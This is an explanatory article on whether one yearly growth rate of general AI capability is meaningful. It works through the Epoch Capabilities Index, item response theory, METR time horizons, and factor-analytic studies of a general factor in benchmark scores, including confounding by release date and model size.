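# Whether a Single Yearly Growth Rate of General AI Capability Is Meaningful

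## What a yearly growth rate of AI capability asserts

A yearly growth rate of AI capability is a single number for how much the general ability of AI systems rises in a year. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capability index since September 2024. No instrument measures general capability directly, as a ruler measures height, so researchers infer it from test results with a statistical model. The growth rate therefore depends on the assumptions of the statistical model as well as on the progress of AI.

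### Benchmarks, indices and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, on which researchers score AI models, usually by the share of tasks a model solves. A single benchmark measures progress poorly over long periods because most models score near zero when it is new, and later the best models score near 100%, so further improvement no longer shows. Researchers call this loss of room at the top saturation, and Epoch AI reports that it tends to set in within one to three years.

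To compare models over longer spans, researchers analyse many benchmarks together as a set called a battery. A composite index turns a model's results on a battery into one score. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computed from 41 benchmarks in mid-2026.

Growth rates usually describe the frontier, meaning the best score any model has reached by a given date. A model that sets no record does not change the frontier. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 161.6 on the ECI and does not enter the trend, because the company's Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 six weeks earlier. The rate therefore describes only the models that set records. The average model, or the model most people use, may improve at a different pace.

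### The current rates

Epoch AI calculated its figure of 14 points a year by fitting a straight line to the scores of the thirteen reasoning models that held the record when they were released, using data as of 1 September 2026. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The first of the thirteen, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the last, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of about 26 points in 21 months. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

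In an earlier analysis of data through December 2025, Epoch AI split the record by date instead and found growth of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after (90% interval 13 to 18). Both analyses put the recent pace at roughly 14 to 15 points a year, though researchers dispute how much of the 2024 change in pace is due to AI and how much is due to the tests.

The other common headline concerns the time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs most models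 about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the frontier horizon had doubled every 196 days since the series began in 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. Shortening the doubling time from four months to three doubles the yearly growth factor, from eight to sixteen.

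On a chart with linear axes, the ECI frontier looks like a straight line and the time horizon looks like an exponential curve, although the two series cover largely the same models. The table below compares four of these models. The ECI values are from September 2026, and the horizons are rounded METR figures taken from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last column is calculated from the others.

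| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon | Doublings of the horizon since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours | 7.5 |

The ECI grows by adding points, while the time horizon grows by multiplying. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) converts time horizons to logarithms before fitting trends to them, which makes the two series resemble each other. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is equivalent to 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The same year of progress is a steady gain of 14 points on one scale and a sevenfold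 increase on the other, so whether capability growth is linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it.

The exchange rate between ECI points and doublings of the time horizon may also have drifted. In the table, GPT-4 and o1 are 16.5 ECI points and 3.3 doublings apart, or 5 points per doubling. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 5 points and two doublings apart, or 2.5 points per doubling. Measurement error could explain the difference, since METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out. But if the drift is real, a constant growth rate on the ECI means that the time horizon is doubling ever faster, and whether AI progress is speeding up depends on which measure one uses.

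### How the ECI joins different benchmarks

The ECI rests on item response theory, a statistical framework from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. In the version that Epoch AI uses, each model has one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two, its difficulty *D* and its discrimination *a*. The formula that connects them is:

expected score = logistic(*a* × (*C* − *D*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

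The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here it is the link function, the assumed curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Difficulty is the capability level at which the expected score is 50%. Discrimination sets how steeply the expected score rises with capability.

On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty has a gap of −1, and the formula gives a score of 1 / (1 + 2.72), or 27%. At a gap of 0 it gives 50%. A model two units above the difficulty should score 1 / (1 + 0.135), or 88%. Two more units, for a gap of 4, raise the score by only ten percentage points, to 98%. A benchmark therefore separates models well only when their capabilities are near its difficulty. For this reason, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark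 scores lie between 10% and 90%.

On the published scale the units are smaller, so the discriminations are smaller too. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a discrimination of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has one of 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a gain of 20 percentage points, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a gain of 47. Averaging raw percentage-point gains would therefore mix the models' progress with the tests' discrimination.

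Overlapping results let the formula place different benchmarks on one scale. Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, each with a discrimination of 1.

- The oldest model took only the easy benchmark and scored 27%. It lies one unit below the difficulty of that benchmark.
- The middle model took both. It scored 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it two units above that one, and 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts it one unit below the other. The hard benchmark is therefore three units harder than the easy one.
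- The newest model took only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals the difficulty of the hard benchmark.

The newest model is then four units above the oldest. The two never took the same test, so the comparison depends entirely on the middle model.

In practice, nobody knows the discriminations in advance and scores contain noise, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together from the available results. New results can therefore change a model's estimated capability even if its own scores stay the same. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a value of 154.0 in the data for the analysis that ended in December 2025 and 153.1 in the September 2026 data.

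The formula also does not fix the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the expected scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every discrimination is halved. Epoch AI fixes the zero and the unit by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI point is therefore one twentieth of the distance between those two models, and a rate of 14 points a year means that the frontier advances by seven tenths of that distance each year.

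### Four conditions

To say that AI capability grows by 14 points a year is to assume that capability is a single quantity, that the weights given to different abilities are defensible, that every point represents the same amount of capability, and that the tests measure the same thing throughout.

The ECI describes each model by one number and assumes that this number accounts for the model's results on all the tests. This loses little information if abilities in mathematics, programming and other fields rise and fall together from model to model. Otherwise, the number mixes abilities that change differently, and its growth may not describe the growth of any of them. Epoch AI publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and discusses a model whose mathematics results fit an ECI of 160 while its general ECI is 155. It also warns that a highly specialised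 model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A gap of five points is about four months of frontier progress at the current rate, which is acceptable for many purposes. Much larger gaps would make the general figure a poor guide to any particular ability.

**Defensible weights.** Suppose that in one year the ability to write software rises by 10 points and every other ability by 2. An index that gives software half the weight rises by 6 points, and one that gives it a quarter rises by 4. Both calculations are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer either. The weights in Epoch AI's ECI come from its choice of benchmarks and from the fitted model, rather than being set by hand. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and the model gives more weight to those that carry the most statistical signal. A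 benchmark can be very informative about how models rank and still matter little to an employer or a regulator, so this procedure needs a defence just as hand-set weights would.

**Equal units.** On an ordinal scale, only the order of values has meaning, as with finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences between values represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, so "twice as much" has meaning, as with length.

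An ordinal scale is enough to say which of two models is more capable. A yearly rate needs an interval scale, because it treats a point the frontier gained in 2024 as equal to one it gained in 2026. Epoch AI says the ECI has this property, at least in theory, so a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that the modelling assumptions, including the link function, determine the size of the steps. Nobody claims the index has a true zero, so a rise from 150 to 165 does not mean a model is 10% more capable.

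Comparing two growth rates also requires equal units. In November 2026 METR reported on Anthropic's internal research, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and described this as roughly two years of historical progress in one. The interval covers noise in the estimate, but not the possibility that a point near the top of the scale is a smaller or larger step than a point further down. The time horizon has the same problem, even though minutes have a true zero. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is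 a tenfold increase.

A yearly growth rate assumes that the same thing is being measured throughout the period. Benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them, so the tests that distinguish the models of 2023 are of little use for those of 2026. Models tested on both older and newer benchmarks therefore have to link the scale across periods. This works if each benchmark relates to capability in the same way for old and new models, a condition known as measurement invariance. Training for the test can violate this condition. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, and that the ECI then overestimates some models.

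In the three-model example, such an error in the middle model's score would distort the measured growth between the other two. Suppose that the developer trained the middle model on material close to the easy benchmark, and that it would otherwise have scored 73% there, not 88%. Its true position is then one unit above the easy benchmark rather than two. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder than the easy one instead of three, and the newest model is three units above the oldest instead of four. A quarter of the measured growth between the oldest and newest models would come from training the middle model for a test that the newest model never took.

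## The general factor in benchmark scores

If general capability is one quantity, models that do well on one benchmark should also do well on the others. People's scores on mental tests follow this pattern. Every test correlates positively with every other, which psychologists call a positive manifold. They summarise it with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores. Since 2023, several research groups have applied the same method, factor analysis, to AI models' benchmark scores.

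### From scores to loadings

Factor analysis starts from a score matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) compiled one for 591 language models and 12 tests. Three of these tests are enough to show the procedure. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and the third test covers high-school US history.

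Researchers first put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average from the models' scores and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The models averaged 72% on HellaSwag and 18% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points on both. A model that scored 83% on HellaSwag and 39% on GSM8K is therefore about half a standard deviation above average on HellaSwag and one standard deviation above average on GSM8K.

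The second step measures how closely scores on each pair of tests are related. Researchers multiply each model's two standardised scores and average the products over all models to get the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 0.58 between HellaSwag and GSM8K, 0.82 between HellaSwag and US history, and 0.67 between GSM8K and US history. These values form the correlation matrix.

The third step finds the weighted sum of the three standardised scores that spreads the models out most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights could increase the spread without limit. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the three tests have a total variance of 3. If the tests were uncorrelated, every such weighted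 sum would have a variance of 1. If they were perfectly correlated, the first eigenvalue would be 3, leaving no variance for a second component.

For these three tests, the best weights are 0.585 for HellaSwag, 0.538 for GSM8K and 0.607 for US history, and the first eigenvalue is 2.38. The first component therefore accounts for 2.38 / 3, or 79%, of the total variance. The other two components, with eigenvalues of 0.45 and 0.17, are uncorrelated with the first.

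A test's loading on a component is its weight multiplied by the square root of the component's eigenvalue. For HellaSwag, this gives 0.585 × 1.544 = 0.903. The loading is the correlation between the test and the component, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the component accounts for, which is 82% for HellaSwag.

### Total variance and shared variance

A common factor reflects only the variance that tests share, while a principal component also includes variance specific to one test, such as the effect of an unusual question format. In the common-factor model, each standardised score is the AI model's position on the factor multiplied by the test's loading, plus a remainder unique to that test. The remainders are uncorrelated, so the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

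With three tests, this condition determines the loadings. The squared loading of HellaSwag is its correlation with GSM8K times its correlation with US history, divided by the correlation between GSM8K and US history:

0.58 × 0.82 / 0.67 = 0.71

The same calculation for the other tests gives the right-hand half of this table.

| Test | Loading on the first principal component | Share of variance | Loading on the common factor | Share of variance |
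|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.903 | 82% | 0.843 | 71% |
| GSM8K | 0.832 | 69% | 0.688 | 47% |
| US history | 0.937 | 88% | 0.973 | 95% |
| Average | | 79% | | 71% |

The two methods give different shares for the same data, so percentages are higher in studies that use principal components than in those that use common factors. The gap is widest for GSM8K, which correlates least with the other tests and so has the most variance of its own.

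Three tests provide little evidence about whether there is a single factor, because three loadings can almost always reproduce three correlations. A fourth test can show that a single factor does not fit. WinoGrande, which asks models to complete ambiguous sentences, has a correlation of 0.89 with US history. Under a single factor, dividing by US history's loading gives WinoGrande a loading of 0.89 / 0.973 = 0.915. Multiplying that by HellaSwag's loading predicts a correlation between the two of 0.915 × 0.843 = 0.77. The actual correlation is 0.95, so WinoGrande and HellaSwag have something in common beyond the general factor. Yet adding WinoGrande raises the first component's share of the variance from 79% to 83%, so a large share does not guarantee that one factor explains the correlations.

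### How many factors to keep

An analysis of 12 tests produces 12 eigenvalues, and researchers have to decide how many reflect real dimensions rather than noise. The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor should account for at least as much variance as a single test. In the three-test example, only the first eigenvalue is above 1.

The rule is lenient when there are many tests and few models. Eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always average 1, so chance correlations push some above 1 even when the tests have nothing in common. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, 60 models with random scores on 44 unrelated tests would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1, the largest a little over 3.

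Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed threshold with a simulated one. Researchers generate many random datasets with the same numbers of models and tests as the real one and calculate their eigenvalues. They keep the first factor if the real first eigenvalue exceeds almost all the simulated first eigenvalues. They repeat the comparison for the second eigenvalue and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. For example, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses 500 simulated datasets and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. Ilić and Gignac cite research in which parallel analysis gave the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

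### The first studies of language models

In an early factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict the next piece of a text). They had no clear theory of the structure in advance, so they let the data determine the number of factors. The sample was small for the method, with only two more models than tasks, so they checked the results by repeating the analysis with Bayesian statistics.

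Ilić and Gignac's sample was twenty times larger. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. The correlations between the 12 tests were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they explored the data without it. Parallel analysis supported one factor, but a one-factor model fitted the correlations poorly. They required a Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit, of at least 0.95. The one-factor model scored 0.81 and a two-factor model 0.87.

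A bifactor model finally fitted the data. In this model, every test loads on the general factor and some also load on a narrower one, which here covered specialised knowledge and reading. Ilić and Gignac also had to allow for extra correlations within three pairs of similar tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with a typical 40% to 50% in people. Loadings on it ranged from 0.64 to 0.96.

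The tests may explain part of why the correlations are higher than in people. Many of the benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, so random error does little to weaken the correlations. Among the six tests with at most 52 questions, the mean correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people. The battery was also narrower than a full intelligence test, with no tests of spatial ability, for example, and similar tests correlate more strongly. Ilić and Gignac also compared their models with people on verbal tests only, where the correlations in people average 0.55 to 0.60, and the gap shrank but did not close.

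They named their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence". In earlier work, Gignac and a co-author had argued that language models may show achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training, rather than intelligence, which requires solving new kinds of problems. The 2024 study leaves open whether the factor represents achievement or intelligence. Correlations cannot settle this, because a model that trained on more material in every subject would also do better on every test.

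### Evidence from newer models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a similar pattern in newer and harder benchmarks. They factor-analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

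The benchmarks include tests of science, competition mathematics, programming, following instructions and using the command line, and all of them load strongly on the factor. GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, has the highest loading, at 0.943, so the factor accounts for 89% of its variance. Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very difficult expert questions, has the lowest, at 0.768, so the factor accounts for 59% of its variance. The reported 75% is the average of the ten squared loadings.

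Epoch AI measured the correlations between benchmarks by rank, comparing only the order in which two benchmarks place the models, because saturation distorts the distances between scores. The median correlation was 0.73 across 17 or 15 benchmarks (Epoch AI gives both counts). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If coding and mathematics were largely separate abilities, this gap should be much larger. Epoch AI cites these correlations as a reason for building the ECI around a single capability factor.

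Correlations of 0.73 and a factor that explains 75% of the variance are almost the same finding. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.75, a common factor would explain exactly 75% of their variance. The share of variance a factor explains is therefore roughly the average correlation between tests, and it has the same weaknesses.

One weakness of these correlations is that they depend on which models are sampled. Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, and it warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly. METR's results, for instance, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.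 Benchmarks may therefore agree less about models released in the same month than the median correlation of 0.73 across all pairs suggests.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual puzzles in which the task is to complete a grid of shapes, a standard test of abstract reasoning in people. The models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on conventional benchmarks, though with ten models this estimate is very uncertain. The combined score on all of the study's own tests, which also cover spatial updating and adapting to changed rules, correlated at 0.86 with the same average. The general factor thus extends to some unfamiliar tests, but perhaps not to all.

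### Why one study finds eight factors

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors. They gave the factors labels such as general language understanding, comprehension of long documents, specialised knowledge, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Like Haznitrama and colleagues, they used principal axis factoring, which repeatedly estimates how much variance each task shares with the others and extracts factors from that shared variance until the estimates settle. The extraction method therefore does not explain the difference between one factor and eight.

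Some of the difference between the studies in the number of factors comes from the rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues combined the Kaiser rule with a requirement that the factors together account for 85% of the variance, which calls for at least a second factor whenever the first accounts for less. The factor found by Haznitrama and colleagues accounted for 75% and would not have met that requirement alone, although parallel analysis supported no others.

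The battery was also broader, with sentiment classification, summaries, dialogue, legal questions and tests of social bias. More varied tasks give more opportunities for separate factors to appear.

Another reason is rotation, which changes how variance is divided among factors but not how well the factors reproduce the correlations. Suppose four tests each load 0.8 on a general factor. On a second factor, the two language tests load 0.4 and the two mathematics tests load −0.4. The general factor accounts for 64% of the variance and the second for 16%.

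Maimon and colleagues used varimax rotation, which looks for factors on which a few tests load heavily and the rest load weakly. In the four-test example, it turns both factors by 45 degrees. The language tests then load 0.85 on one factor and 0.28 on the other, and the mathematics tests do the reverse. Each factor accounts for 40% of the variance, and neither looks general. The two factors still account for 80% in total, and the predicted correlations don't change. Eight rotated skills can therefore describe the same data as a strong general factor with several weaker ones.

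When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models or any single task, their eight factors changed little. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, while a ninth or tenth added little. This is good evidence that the tasks contain structure beyond a single dimension. Maimon and colleagues chose eight to balance statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and they do not claim it is the one correct number.

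Other studies also show how much the number of factors depends on the rule used to choose it. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, yet parallel analysis allows up to three. The study uses three but reports that using two, or more than three, sometimes predicts results better. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) keeps three factors for the questions in six benchmarks because they remain stable and interpretable when the data are split at random. In Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), only one component passes the Kaiser rule, and it explains 90% of the variance, but that analysis covers just 19 models and five benchmarks.

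The number of factors is therefore weak evidence for or against a single capability. The size of the first factor before rotation is more informative because it does not depend on how many factors a researcher keeps. In the analyses that report it, the first factor or component accounts for 66% to 90% of the variance.

### From variance to growth

A large first factor makes a single ranking of models useful. If a factor accounts for 75% of the variance, a model that ranks high on it will usually do well on any benchmark in the set, including those it has not been tested on. Indices that weight the benchmarks differently will also rank the models in much the same order. This supports the ECI's use of one number to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

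The remaining quarter of the variance still allows sizable differences between models with the same general capability. Because standard deviation is the square root of variance, the standard deviation of these models' scores on a typical benchmark is half that of the whole sample. If scores on a coding benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, two models at the same general level could easily be 10 points apart.

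A single factor can explain most of the variance in benchmark scores even when raw scores improve at very different rates, because factor analysis starts by standardizing the scores on each benchmark. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 10%, 20% and 30% on one benchmark, and 10%, 40% and 70% on another. Scores on the second benchmark rise three times as fast, but standardizing makes the two series identical. Their correlation is 1, and one factor accounts for all the variance.

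A general factor also does not establish that equal differences in score represent equal gains in capability. Suppose three models released a year apart score 10, 20 and 30. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900. The models stay in the same order, so every rank correlation is unchanged, but the two equal yearly gains of 10 become gains of 300 and 500, which makes steady progress look like acceleration. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 would be the same on either scale, so it cannot show which scale describes growth correctly.

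A factor can also account for most of the variance without being a capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a proxy for model size. Larger models tend to do better on every test, so scores correlate positively whether or not the tests draw on a common ability. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so size explains an important part of the factor's variation in that sample but leaves most of it unexplained.

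A yearly rate also requires the factor to relate to the tests in the same way for old and new models. Maimon and colleagues fitted their eight factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The average squared error, on a standardised scale, was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. Some increase is normal when a statistical model is applied to data it was not fitted to. Maimon and colleagues interpret the result as movement within the existing set of skills rather than the appearance of new ones. But even with eight factors instead of one, the structure fitted to older models described newer ones less accurately.

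## How the choice of benchmarks and models shapes the general factor

The same benchmarks can produce a strong general factor in one group of models and a weak one in another, and adding or dropping a few tests can also change the factor. The shares of 66% to 90% in the studies above therefore depend on which models and tests each study included.

### Unrelated abilities that rise together

Height correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age, and most of that correlation disappears among children of the same age. Release dates can create the same kind of correlation between the abilities of AI models.

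Suppose translation and geometry are unrelated abilities, but developers improve both every year. A model's score in each is a trend value, which depends only on its release date, plus a variation specific to that model and ability. The variations are independent of each other and of the trend. In a sample that spans several years, the trend values have a standard deviation of 2 and the variations have a standard deviation of 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so each score has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The two scores share only the trend, which has a variance of 4, so their correlation is 4 / 5 = 0.8.

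Models released within a few months of each other differ much less in their trend values. If the standard deviation of the trend is 0.5, its variance is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. When two tests correlate at *r*, the first principal component accounts for (1 + *r*) / 2 of the variance, which is 50% if the tests are uncorrelated. Its share is 90% in the long sample and 60% in the short one, although the abilities are unrelated in both.

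If twelve otherwise unrelated abilities followed this trend, the first component would explain 82% of the variance in the long sample and 27% in the short one. A share of about 80% could therefore come from a single ability or from twelve that improve together. But in the twelve-ability example, release date would explain 98% of the variance in the models' average scores, because averaging cancels most of the independent variation. If date explains much less than that in real data, a shared trend cannot be the only reason for the large first component.

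### Adjusting scores for release date

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much of the general factor depends on release dates. The data come from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026, which listed 548 configurations, each being one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Of these, 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to enter the dataset, but the main results use only the 96 that had scores on all of the study's twelve benchmarks.

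Four of the twelve are economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether a model can use tools to complete multi-step tasks. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions.

Zhu set four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, and a numerical threshold for each before collecting the data.

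| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5%, supported |
| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variance | 50.5%, supported |
| Date adjustment weakens the factor | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Loadings of at least 0.40 on a factor that parallel analysis keeps | No separate factor, not supported |
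| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Supported with linear methods, reversed with tree methods |

Parallel analysis supported only one factor, because the first eigenvalue (9.53) was above its chance threshold of 1.79 and the second (0.91) was below its threshold of 1.57. A single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to calculate the first one's share, which was 74.5%.

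Zhu adjusted for date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and replacing every score with its distance from the line. In the translation and geometry example, this adjustment would lower the correlation from 0.8 to zero. In Zhu's data, it lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. Release date explained about half of the factor's variance, far less than the 98% in the twelve-ability example. Both results suggest that the models' scores have more in common than a trend over time.

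The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no fall and with one twice as large as estimated. When Zhu kept only the best configuration of each model, which cut the sample from 96 rows to 89, the first factor's share rose to 90.2% and the fall after date adjustment grew to 24.1 points. Missing a 15-point threshold by a tenth of a point means little when removing seven rows can move the share by 16 points.

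Zhu also acknowledges setting that threshold after misreading an earlier result by Kearns. The plan predates the data by 59 minutes according to file timestamps, which are weaker evidence than a public registration.

### Predicting a benchmark from the others

A factor too small for parallel analysis to keep can still contain useful information. To test this, Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One version of the prediction used a model's average score on those benchmarks, and another used its scores on three factors. Zhu fitted each version on four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, re-estimating the factors each time so that the test models could not influence them.

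Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, explained 77% of the variance in economic scores using the average score and 81% using the three factors. Using the factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the improvement on τ²-Bench included zero. The overall gain was almost the same when the data had one row per model.

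Methods that combine many decision trees gave the opposite result: using the three factors increased the error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Tree methods usually need data from more than 96 models, and even with the average score as input, they predicted economic scores less accurately than ridge regression did. The linear result therefore deserves more weight, but Zhu had not specified in the plan which method would decide the question.

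Using three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average with ridge regression. This suggests that the battery contains information that a single index does not capture, but not that economic work is a separate ability. Zhu also did not leave out all the economic benchmarks at once, so scores on related benchmarks could have helped predict each other.

The gain of four percentage points is modest for a composite index. A single number already captures most of what the other benchmarks can predict about economic scores, at least for models on this leaderboard.

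### Differences in model size

Model size can create correlations in the same way as release date. Kearns studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. Parameter count explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the subtask.

Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask's scores as a function of model size, then correlated the subtasks' distances from their curves. This adjustment for size lowered the mean correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%. This only partly supports Kearns's view that the factor is a proxy for size, since three quarters of the mean correlation remains.

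Kearns's statistical models show a larger drop, from 72% to 41% of the common variance, which comes from transforming the scores to undo the S-shaped curve. The model of the raw scores gives 72%, and the models of the transformed scores give 41% whether or not they include size. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation raised the share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Shares of common variance can therefore depend heavily on how researchers treat the scores, even when the AI models and tests stay the same.

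The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The correlation was about +0.50 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected subset of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size, because larger models do better on both tests even if models good at one otherwise tend to be worse at the other.

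The correlation between two tests limits how well any single index can represent both. If the tests correlate at *r*, no index can have a correlation above √((1 + *r*) / 2) with both. At +0.50 the limit is 0.87, so one number can represent both tests well. At −0.64 it is 0.42, so any index would represent at least one of them poorly. The subset shows that a correlation can reverse, but not how common such reversals are.

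### Differences between periods

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* groups models by release date, which reduces the effect of the time trend. The table shows results for the benchmarks MMLU (academic subjects), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval (programming).

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
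| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that capabilities have diversified since developers began to train specialised reasoning models. But the 64% figure comes from only four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, so 64% is close to what chance would produce. Four models are also too few for parallel analysis, and Krakauer describes the second factor in this period as suggestive.

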